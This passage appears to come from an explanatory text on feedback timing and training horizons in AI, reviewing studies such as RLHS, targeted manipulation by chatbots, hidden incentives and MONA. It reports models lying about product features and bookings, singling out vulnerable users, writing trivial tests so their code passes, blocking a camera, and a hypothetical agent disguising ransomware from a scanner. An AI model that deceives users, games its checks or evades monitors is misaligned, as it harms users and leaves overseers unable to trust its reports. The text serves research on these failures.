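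In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of the rating's timing. Their chatbots advised customers who were choosing a product, a restaurant or an online course from three options. The chatbot could see a table with the price and eight features of each option, but the customer couldn't and had to ask.

The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. If the two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

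A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, made its purchase decisions and judged which store had served it better. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons per task for training. With immediate feedback, the customer compared the stores without knowing how the purchases had turned out. With partial hindsight, the customer first saw limited information about the outcome, such as whether the item met the requirement.

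The table gives the results for the shopping task with Llama-2-7B as the chatbot. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model, while DPO trains directly on the preference pairs. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
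| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, the customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been better off buying nothing. Since a failed purchase is the only outcome that scores below zero, an average true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. In one example, the chatbot recommended the cheapest television and said it had 8K resolution, although its table didn't give a resolution for that model. Satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell, and the restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

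Liang and colleagues then had 200 people do the shopping task with versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. The participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item. Returns served as a measure of regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
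| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' ratings before the outcome were nearly the same, so a developer looking only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. For the model trained on immediate feedback, these early ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

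This experiment isolates the effect of collecting feedback too early. The test products came from the same generator as the training products, so there was no distribution shift, and the only difference was what the customer knew when giving feedback. But the purchases were hypothetical and the whole session took about five minutes, so the second rating shows how people react to learning that they were misled, not how they react to living with a bad purchase for a year.

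Some of the damage also carried over when the task changed. Before training, Llama-3-8B's accuracy at spotting made-up answers in a question-answering benchmark was 57%. After training on the shopping task alone, it fell to 50% with immediate feedback and was 58% with hindsight feedback.

### Why simulated hindsight helps, and where it would fail

When customers rate a conversation straight away, they have to guess how their purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. Suppose a television lacks 8K resolution, but the chatbot has made the customer 90% sure that it has this feature. If the price is acceptable, the customer expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and rates the service accordingly, although the true utility is −1.

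Hindsight replaces the guess with an outcome from a world model, which predicts what happens after the customer acts. The developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input, so a lie can change what the customer buys but not how well the television works. The world model doesn't have to be very good for this to help. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own model as the world model, true utility with PPO was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 when they used a larger model.

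With partial hindsight, though, the customer learns only about the item they bought. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model qualified, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the customer found nothing to complain about afterward. Liang and colleagues warn that partial hindsight could still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices or deceive customers about them.

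Hindsight also has a horizon of its own. Liang and colleagues prove that if the simulation covers N steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

times the difference between the largest and smallest possible reward. With N = 50, this is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 but about 60 at γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore of little use for harms that build up slowly unless the simulation runs for a long time.

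The shopping task is also unusually easy to simulate because the answer is in a table, whereas there is no table showing whether months of reassuring conversations will leave somebody lonelier. If a world model always overlooked such a harm, training would not penalise the chatbot for causing it and could make the harm worse, just as overoptimisation exploits a reward model's errors. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not be enough for complex, multi-stage processes.

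### Users who can be manipulated

Everyone in the shopping task was equally easy to mislead because nobody could see the table. Real users differ in how easily they are misled, and a chatbot often knows something about the person it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated what a model learns if only a few of its users reward harmful replies.

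They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model held a large number of conversations, the simulated users scored its replies, and the researchers trained it towards the best-scoring conversations and away from the worst. They built four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-talk, users describe a problem such as drinking, gambling or violent urges, and want encouragement to go on.
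- In booking-assistance, users ask for a ticket, but the booking tool fails and they can't see the error.
- In action-advice, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- In political-questions, users reveal their opinions in the way they ask.

When every user gave feedback that could be gamed, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and theft, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of smoking and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly.

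Realistically, not everyone in therapy-talk would reward bad advice, so the researchers then varied the share of users who would. These "gameable" users had background profiles suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' profiles suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the profiles didn't say that the users were gullible.

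Suppose the 2% always give harmful replies a thumbs-up and good replies a thumbs-down, and all other users do the reverse. A model that gives everyone good replies earns approval 98% of the time, and one that gives everyone harmful replies earns it 2% of the time. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the replies it likes earns approval every time. Training therefore rewards the model for telling them apart, even though this affects only two conversations in a hundred.

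Tests on the general population can easily miss this. Williams and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and found that training on user feedback often did not change the scores. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The benchmark questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour in training, so this distribution shift hid the problem.

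Two remedies helped only partly. Mixing in standard safety data improved the benchmark scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm. In booking-assistance, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned a subtler deception: it talked users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

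In the failed booking case, the rating came too early, before the user found out that there was no ticket. In the therapy-talk case, the damage also comes later, but anyone else reading the conversation could see at once that the advice was bad, so the main problem was who gave the rating. For the same reason, crediting each reply only with immediate approval does not cure sycophancy. The environment did not change between training and testing in either case.

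These were simulations with conversations of only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues call the action-advice setup unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but this training was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve, but their experiments can't confirm this.

Later work with real users supports one of their assumptions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for exchanges that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. Even the most common type, a distorted view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations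 that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

So some real users do approve of replies that may harm them, and they are a small minority, as in the 2% experiment. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the riskier reply. These findings don't show that any chatbot in public use has learned to pick out vulnerable people. The researchers mostly rated the potential for harm from transcripts, without knowing what happened afterwards. In a few cases, they could see that people had sent personal messages the chatbot wrote for them and later regretted it, one of them explaining that "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before the message was sent could not have reflected that regret.

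### The argument about "alignment myopia"

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that the problem is general. They use "alignment myopia" to mean that developers focus on what users prefer in the moment and pay too little attention to what happens later. They base their argument on a review of other research and report no new experiment.

Denton and colleagues argue that developers rely heavily on ratings and comparisons of single replies. These ratings are affected by immediate benefits, such as relief, speed and confidence, but not by harms that build up over months, such as lost skills or dependence. They add that Constitutional AI, which trains models on written principles as well as ratings, still generally involves judging replies in isolation.

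The experiments by Liang and Williams support the claim that immediate feedback can reward bad advice. It is harder to say whether such feedback dominates the training of today's chatbots. OpenAI says that user approval is one signal among several, and that another signal had been limiting its influence in GPT-4o.

The rest of the argument relies on studies of how long-term AI use affects people. One that Denton and colleagues cite followed cancer specialists for a year and found that early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. This is worrying, but it isn't evidence about rewards, because doctors who hand over a task can get out of practice even if the system is honest and its developers trained it on long-term outcomes. Denton and colleagues accept that training is not the only cause of the harms they describe. They also cite benefits, including reduced loneliness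 among some users of AI companions.

To connect the two parts, a trial would have to vary a behaviour rewarded by immediate approval and follow people long enough to see the consequences.

### Trials that followed people for longer

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came close to testing this. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none at all. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day for three weeks about personal matters such as relationships and careers. The three chatbots differed only in their instructions on how to respond to people's opinions.

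The sycophantic chatbot got the best ratings after each session. Its users felt more understood than users of the neutral chatbot, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. But over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

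The difference in satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. People didn't spend less time with others. In the analysis, the contrast with the chatbot appears to explain part of the effect. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points.

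Neither the chatbots nor their instructions changed during the trial, and each chatbot started every conversation with no memory of earlier ones. So the lower satisfaction looks like a drawback that single-session ratings don't capture. The users may also have gradually changed, since they felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went on. A chatbot trained on the reactions of first-time users would then be talking to people whose expectations it had helped to change. The trial can't show that training on approval produces sycophancy, because the researchers used instructions to create it. But it does show that behaviour people rate highly in each session can be followed by a worse result later.

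Repeated use alone can also change how people see a chatbot, so these trials need a comparison group. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, some had one that knew their answers to a long questionnaire, and the rest had one with no personal information. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated use, and much less from personalisation. Without the last group, the researchers could easily have attributed these changes to personalisation. The conditions stayed the same all week, so the changes were in the users, and a first-day rating would have missed them. Five days is still too short to reveal most of the harms that Denton and colleagues have in mind.

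Longer-term studies often provide weaker evidence about causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that, among 439 people, continued use of chatbots for companionship predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. This is consistent with a delayed harm, but a separate change in people's lives could also have caused both the chatbot use and the lower well-being. For example, having friends move away may make someone feel worse and lead them to turn to a chatbot.

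Repeated use can also do good. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app, among university students. Students with the app improved in positive emotions and sense of belonging compared with a control group. Flourish is designed to improve well-being, so the result is weak evidence about general chatbots, but it shows that chatting with an AI system over a long period isn't inherently harmful.

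### Whose judgement should count?

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This extends the horizon, but a longer horizon does not fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. Denton and colleagues point to recommender systems, the algorithms that choose posts and videos on social media. Platforms realised that clicks were a poor guide to what users wanted in the long run, and many turned to measures such as whether people kept coming back. But people also keep coming back to things they are addicted to.

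Rewarding what is good for users instead of what they like requires someone to decide what is good for them. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because it seemed to understand them best. Some of them may have knowingly chosen comfort over good advice. Sharma and colleagues note that the high ratings for risky conversations could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others.

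Denton and colleagues recognise this danger of paternalism. Because ideas of well-being differ between people and cultures, they don't want developers to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by whose values. They also point out that something can benefit one person but harm others, and that the first person's ratings would not show this harm.

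Asking users for another rating later avoids part of the difficulty, because the judgement remains their own. This works well for televisions, since a customer who wanted 8K resolution still wants it after learning that the set lacks it. It is less reliable for a chatbot that people confide in for months, because the conversations may have changed what they expect from their friends, and the later rating would reflect those new expectations.

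## Are policies trained with a short horizon short-sighted, and is that safer?

Developers could deliberately shorten the training horizon instead of collecting later ratings. If training credits an action only for what happens in the current step, it should give a policy no incentive to learn to change people, sensors or tests for its own later benefit.

This reasoning has two weak points. Setting γ to 0 doesn't always keep later rewards out of training, and a policy trained only on immediate scores can still plan for the distant future. Where a short horizon does make a policy short-sighted, it leaves costs uncounted, as in the offer example. In experiments, though, combining a short horizon with the right kind of reward has prevented some failures.

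### Selection outside the training loop

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether γ = 0 makes a learner ignore the future in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They were worried about distribution shifts that a system causes itself. For example, a news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can earn more by predicting better or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. A myopic recommender should have no reason to drive readers away, since their absence helps only with later predictions.

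The test environment is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now and lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. With γ = 0, the agent should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure in this test because it means the agent has given up immediate reward for a later gain that its designers wanted it to ignore.

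Agents trained with REINFORCE and γ = 0 passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes settings such as the learning rate by running many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it ranks the learners by their latest reward, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes the settings. The rewards and γ stayed the same, but learners in large populations now often cooperated. Shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection, also led to more cooperation.

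This happens because the outer loop compares whole learners, while REINFORCE compares single moves. At the end of an interval, a learner that has cooperated throughout gets 0 and one that has defected throughout gets −0.5, so the cooperator survives. Copying the survivors had the same effect as crediting cooperation with its later benefit, though no gradient update did so.

The effect appeared even when selection happened after every step. Suppose five learners are cooperating and one of them switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so the method copies it over one of the others. On the next step, the copy earns 0.5 because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original earns −0.5 because it had just defected. One step later, both earn −0.5 because both defected on the previous step, and selection starts to replace them with cooperators. Learners that cooperate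 now have usually cooperated before, so their current reward includes the benefit of their own earlier cooperation.

The same correlation can mislead an algorithm that has no outer loop. Q-learning with γ = 0 keeps an average of the rewards each action has earned and usually takes the action with the higher average. If each action followed cooperation as often as defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the learner tends to repeat its last move, so most of its defections follow defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner went on cooperating most of the time, and the pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. This result required a special starting point, including one invented memory of a poorly rewarded defection. Without that starting point, the learner always learned to defect.

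The researchers tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours learners that cooperate. Swapping reduced cooperation to close to the level seen without population-based training, although with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning runs, no learner ended up mostly cooperating.

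Context swapping did not work in a rough simulation of a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article increases simulated readers' interest in its topic, and readers visit more often if they like the top recommendation. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests also drifted further and the mix of readers changed faster. Swapping the recommenders between copies of the service made no clear difference to this drift. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies become different from each other, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another.

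The result matters beyond this tuning method because developers also select between versions of a system. A company could train a chatbot on single replies and then keep whichever version retained the most users after a month. The training horizon would still be one reply, but the chatbot's effects over the month would influence which policy the company kept. The strength of this influence in practice is unknown. Krueger's populations had up to 1,000 learners and went through many rounds of selection, while a company might compare only a few versions.

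### Greedy choices by a long-term metric

A system can also acquire a long horizon just by making predictions and retraining. Suppose a video service recommends three videos per session. For each video, a model predicts how many minutes the user will watch in the rest of the session if the service shows it, and the service picks the video with the highest prediction. Users always watch a clip for 5 minutes. They watch the introduction to a documentary for 2 minutes, the second part for 2 if they have seen the introduction, and the finale for 40 if they have seen both. Otherwise, they don't watch the later parts at all.

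At first the service mostly shows clips, with a few random recommendations to give the model some data about everything else. It then retrains the model on recent sessions. The table shows the predicted minutes after each retraining, ignoring the small effect of the random recommendations.

| Retraining | First video | Second video, after the introduction | Third video, after both parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
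| 1 | clip 15, introduction 12 | clip 10, second part 7 | clip 5, finale 40 |
| 2 | clip 15, introduction 12 | clip 10, second part 42 | clip 5, finale 40 |
| 3 | clip 15, introduction 44 | clip 10, second part 42 | clip 5, finale 40 |

After the first retraining, the service has learned only to show the finale to the rare user who is ready for it. So in the next set of data, the second part leads to 42 minutes. By the third retraining, the introduction looks like the best first choice. The service has learned a plan that gives up three minutes twice to gain 35 at the end, even though every choice was greedy and the model only made predictions.

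This procedure is policy iteration, a standard method for finding long-horizon policies. It alternates between estimating how well the current policy does after each action and switching to the actions with the best estimates. With accurate estimates and a finite problem, it reaches an optimal policy. Real services have noisy predictions and patchy data, so they may not reach one, but retraining still pushes them toward it.

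The service's real horizon is therefore the period its metric covers. If the model predicted only the minutes spent on the current video, the service would always open with a clip, which gets 5 minutes to the introduction's 2. If it predicted the current and next videos together, the clip would still win, with 10 minutes to 4. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) warns that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic. A recommender that picks one item at a time by its predicted effect on next month's viewing looks myopic in its code, but retraining can teach it to prepare users for later recommendations.

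### How the horizon affects manipulation

Carroll and colleagues study cases in which a system changes what people want, and therefore how they rate it. Changing what somebody will watch next can be harmless, as with the introduction to a documentary. In one of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each further one +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total for showing him conspiracy theories is −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three, so converting him gives a positive total only if the system counts at least three steps.

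A one-step horizon removes this incentive, but that protects Bob only if he doesn't already believe the theories. If he does, a myopic system keeps showing them to him because he rates each one highly.

Carroll and his co-authors prove a general version for simple settings in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't change back. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon. A short horizon can help by making slow manipulation impossible to learn, or by ending before the extra reward makes up for the reward given up to cause the change.

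Clickbait, by contrast, gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so it can be the best choice at a one-step horizon and a bad one at longer horizons. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They add that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might make it worthwhile to get users addicted, which takes longer to set up.

Some forms of influence are optimal only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructed examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step and continuing below zero. Influence is optimal at horizons from 6 to 15 steps but not at shorter or longer ones. Lengthening the horizon from 5 to 10 steps would therefore create the problem, while lengthening it from 10 to 20 would remove it. A designer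 can't tell from γ alone which case applies.

### Immediate scores for far-sighted work

In the examples so far, a later reward affected training. A policy can also become far-sighted when every reward is immediate. For example, a model might draft a plan for a pension fund and have an expert score it within the hour. The training horizon is one reply, but the plan gets a good score only if it deals sensibly with the next forty years. Short-horizon training can thus produce work directed at the distant future, along with the skills that such work needs. The length of the horizon doesn't determine whether the policy also comes to pursue distant outcomes for its own ends.

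*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the more familiar example of language models, which are trained to predict the next token but still write coherent paragraphs. An early word in a paragraph often makes sense only because of what comes later, and a model has to take this into account to predict such words well.

The same holds for reinforcement learning when the immediate reward for each action is its long-run value, Q\*. To score well in unfamiliar situations, a policy has to estimate long-run consequences in some way, perhaps by explicit planning or learned rules of thumb. Critics and defenders of myopic training both accept that it need not produce myopic thinking, but they disagree about whether it is safer anyway.

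The critics' main argument is that any set of immediate scores has a long-horizon equivalent. Let M(s, a) be the approval that an overseer gives to action a in situation s. Now define an ordinary reward as

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · E[max M(s′, a′)]

where the last term is the expected approval of the best action in the next situation. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of R has M as its Q\*, so it prefers exactly the same actions as a myopic agent that maximises M. In the offer example with γ = 1, an overseer would give accepting −0.5, and the debt it leaves is worth −1.5. The formula returns −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, the original reward for accepting. On this view, the short horizon adds no safety. It only obliges the overseer to predict consequences that the training algorithm would otherwise have worked out from experience.

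Defenders reply that errors in reward and errors in approval have different effects. A long-horizon agent can exploit a small error in the reward by finding a long series of actions that leads to it. An error in approval affects the actions that the overseer misjudges, and a dangerous plan would require many separate misjudgements in the same direction. For example, a person asked to approve each turn of the boat that circled to collect items would probably not have approved of steering it away from the race.

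Critics answer that a person watching that closely could also have given the circling boat a low reward. They also doubt that people can approve actions without predicting outcomes. If an assistant sends an email, an overseer giving an ordinary reward can wait for the reply, but one giving immediate approval has to guess whether the email was a good idea. They argue that to train a highly capable agent, the overseer would have to approve actions because they lead to good outcomes, including actions that gain the agent more power. Defenders expect the overseer to reject actions that look like grabs for power. They also think an overseer with AI assistance could stay more capable than the agent, and so could judge its actions well enough.

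Letting the overseer wait until the episode ends and then approve each action with hindsight gives up the protection that the short horizon was supposed to provide. If the agent's first ten actions mislead the overseer about the eleventh situation, the overseer will approve all ten, assigning credit just as long-horizon training would have.

### Myopic optimisation with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, built a training method on the defenders' side of this argument. Its name, MONA, stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Where ordinary reinforcement learning adds the discounted later rewards to the immediate one, MONA adds an overseer's approval. In situation sᵢ, it chooses the action a that maximises

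rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. As with an exact shaping potential, the agent can act well in the long run without getting credit for later rewards. Unlike in ordinary training, all its foresight has to come from plans that make sense to the overseer.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns high reward by itself. Multi-step hacks are harder to notice because their early steps can weaken the checks on later ones.

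According to Theorem 3.1 in the paper, MONA narrows what an agent has an incentive to control. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it directly could raise the reward that counts for the current action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each situation affects the next and all later rewards count, so the agent has a control incentive over every later situation and reward. Under MONA, rewards from later steps don't count towards the current action, so the agent has a control incentive only over the action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval.

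The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action, for instance by describing it misleadingly. The theorem also concerns what the training objective rewards, not what a neural network has learned. Farquhar and colleagues say a model could carry out multi-step hacks for reasons that didn't come from this training.

How capable the agent becomes depends on the approval reward, rᴬ. If rᴬ equals the return an expert would get from the next situation on, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. This is one improvement step, like those the video service took. If the overseer kept recalculating rᴬ from the results of each new policy, MONA would become policy iteration and regain a long horizon.

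### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved small programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for its future program, each with an input and the expected output. A second copy of the model, kept fixed during training, scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The model then wrote the program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program.

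Both versions of training used these rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also gave the tests credit for the program's later reward, while MONA did not. The researchers ran each version with ten random seeds and checked the programs against better tests that the model hadn't written. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

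After 300 to 400 training steps, both models were writing better programs, but the one with ordinary training was already writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of words, it tested only single words or an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the model with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model's program sorted the list. Later in training, the programs from the model with ordinary training returned a constant value.

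Even a small difference in reward can make such a hack worthwhile. The length penalty was 0.002 per character, and the instruction that returns the list unchanged is eight characters shorter than the one that sorts it, which reduces the penalty by 0.016. With ordinary training, the model also had a stronger incentive to write easy tests, because they made passing more likely.

The model trained the ordinary way ended with the higher measured reward, but the model trained with MONA did better on the independent tests. Both models had tried multi-step hacks during training, so a failure to discover them doesn't explain the difference.

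In the first step, MONA gave ten copies of one correct test the same reward as ten varied tests, so the result doesn't mean that MONA rewarded better tests. It only removed the extra reward for making the tests useless. The model seems to have kept writing varied tests because it had done so from the start. A model that started out writing trivial tests would have had little incentive to stop.

### Blocking the camera

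The second experiment let the researchers vary the horizon directly. An agent moves around a grid, usually 4×4, that contains two boxes and a hole. It gets +1 for each box it pushes into the hole and −0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box falling in. The designers want the agent to push in one box and stop. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera to block its view and then push both into the hole, for a reward of nearly 2. The second box adds 1 to the reward, while the step penalties total at most 0.5 over a 50-step episode, so blocking the camera always earns more reward if there is time to do it.

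The researchers calculated the best behaviour at optimisation horizons from a single step to the full episode. For approval, they used the value of each situation to an agent that behaves as intended, and in some versions they added random errors to imitate a poor overseer.

With perfect approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. Noisy approval made it fail the task more often at short horizons, but even with large errors, it usually completed the task without hacking at some slightly longer horizon. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, though it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

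The horizon can be longer when the hack is harder. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the more boxes the agent needed to block the view, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A real designer wouldn't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

Farquhar and his co-authors also trained neural networks on the two-box version. In ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to the hack and MONA led to the intended behaviour. When training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA removed the habit in about the time it took to teach the task from scratch. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

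An overseer's job is harder in practice than in the camera experiment. The approval in that experiment came from a policy that already knew the intended solution, while a real overseer has to work out which steps lead towards it. The test-writing experiment is stronger evidence on this point because its overseer checked only part of what mattered. The researchers did not change the task or environment after training in either experiment, so the results concern the horizon and not a later distribution shift.

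Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but did not settle into it under ordinary training, so the researchers could not test whether MONA would prevent it.

### Approval that doesn't wait for results

MONA works only if the approval does not depend on what happened after the action. Suppose the overseer of the test-writing model waits to see the finished program before scoring the tests. If the tests are trivial, the program passes all of them and the overseer approves, so the two-step hack returns even though the training algorithm still looks only one step ahead. In an experiment with loan applications, MONA prevented a hidden use of nationality that ordinary training had produced. The problem returned when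 the approval came from the decisions that a separate, fixed model later made.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help the overseer finish the task alone, but then the agent can only use plans that the overseer could carry out. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action is if the agent continues, without watching what it does next. Simulations are riskier because the agent may exploit them, or may nudge a simulated person into completing a hack. The method that depends most on outcomes is to play out the whole episode in the real environment and score each action by the result, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

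This advice addresses a different failure from the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, in which hindsight feedback improved the chatbots. Hindsight helps when a single reply has misled the rater. But it also rewards the system for whatever made the outcome look good, including earlier steps that interfered with the check. That risk is small when a chatbot sells televisions, but much greater when a model writes the tests that its own work must pass. Farquhar and colleagues favour foresight for future, highly capable systems, and would use other methods against single-step hacks.

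### What a one-step horizon leaves unsolved

Sycophancy like GPT-4o's is a single-step hack, so MONA does not remove the incentive to flatter. The test-writing model could also cheat in one step, by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

The protection also depends on what counts as a step. In a conversation, a step might be one reply, and for an agent on the web it might be one request to a server. If a developer treats a whole afternoon of an agent's work as a single step, MONA does not prevent hacks within that afternoon. The researchers advise making steps small enough that an overseer can judge them accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage in one step, but nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

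Even with small steps, there is no proof that a shorter horizon means fewer hacks. An agent can find a hack by accident if the preparation for it happens to earn reward on its own. The paper includes a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets the highest possible return, 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. The authors consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than ones that training searches for, because long strategies that look good but do harm are hard to find by chance.

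MONA also prevents a policy from learning good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, looked like a blunder to top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. An expert approving each move would probably have scored it low, so a myopic learner would have had no reason to play it. In Go, losing such moves brings no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. In a task with an imperfect reward, a surprising move with a high score could be either a good strategy or a reward hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

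For this reason, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They advised developers to monitor for reward hacking and correct it when they find it, and to consider MONA where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They worry that ordinary training can teach a system to evade its monitor. They imagine an agent that makes money by sending ransomware and is caught by a program that scans outgoing code. If developers penalise the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary training may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no reward for compressing the code unless the overseer sees a good reason to do so, even if the overseer has never thought of this trick.

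## Why can a policy that scores well in training pursue the wrong goal afterwards?

MONA changes which rewards count towards an action, but no choice of horizon can separate two goals that earn the same reward in every training situation. Each update depends only on the policy's actions and the reward that followed. If "heat the occupied room" and "heat the living room" lead to the same actions throughout a winter of training, they also lead to the same updates, so the reward can't favour either goal.

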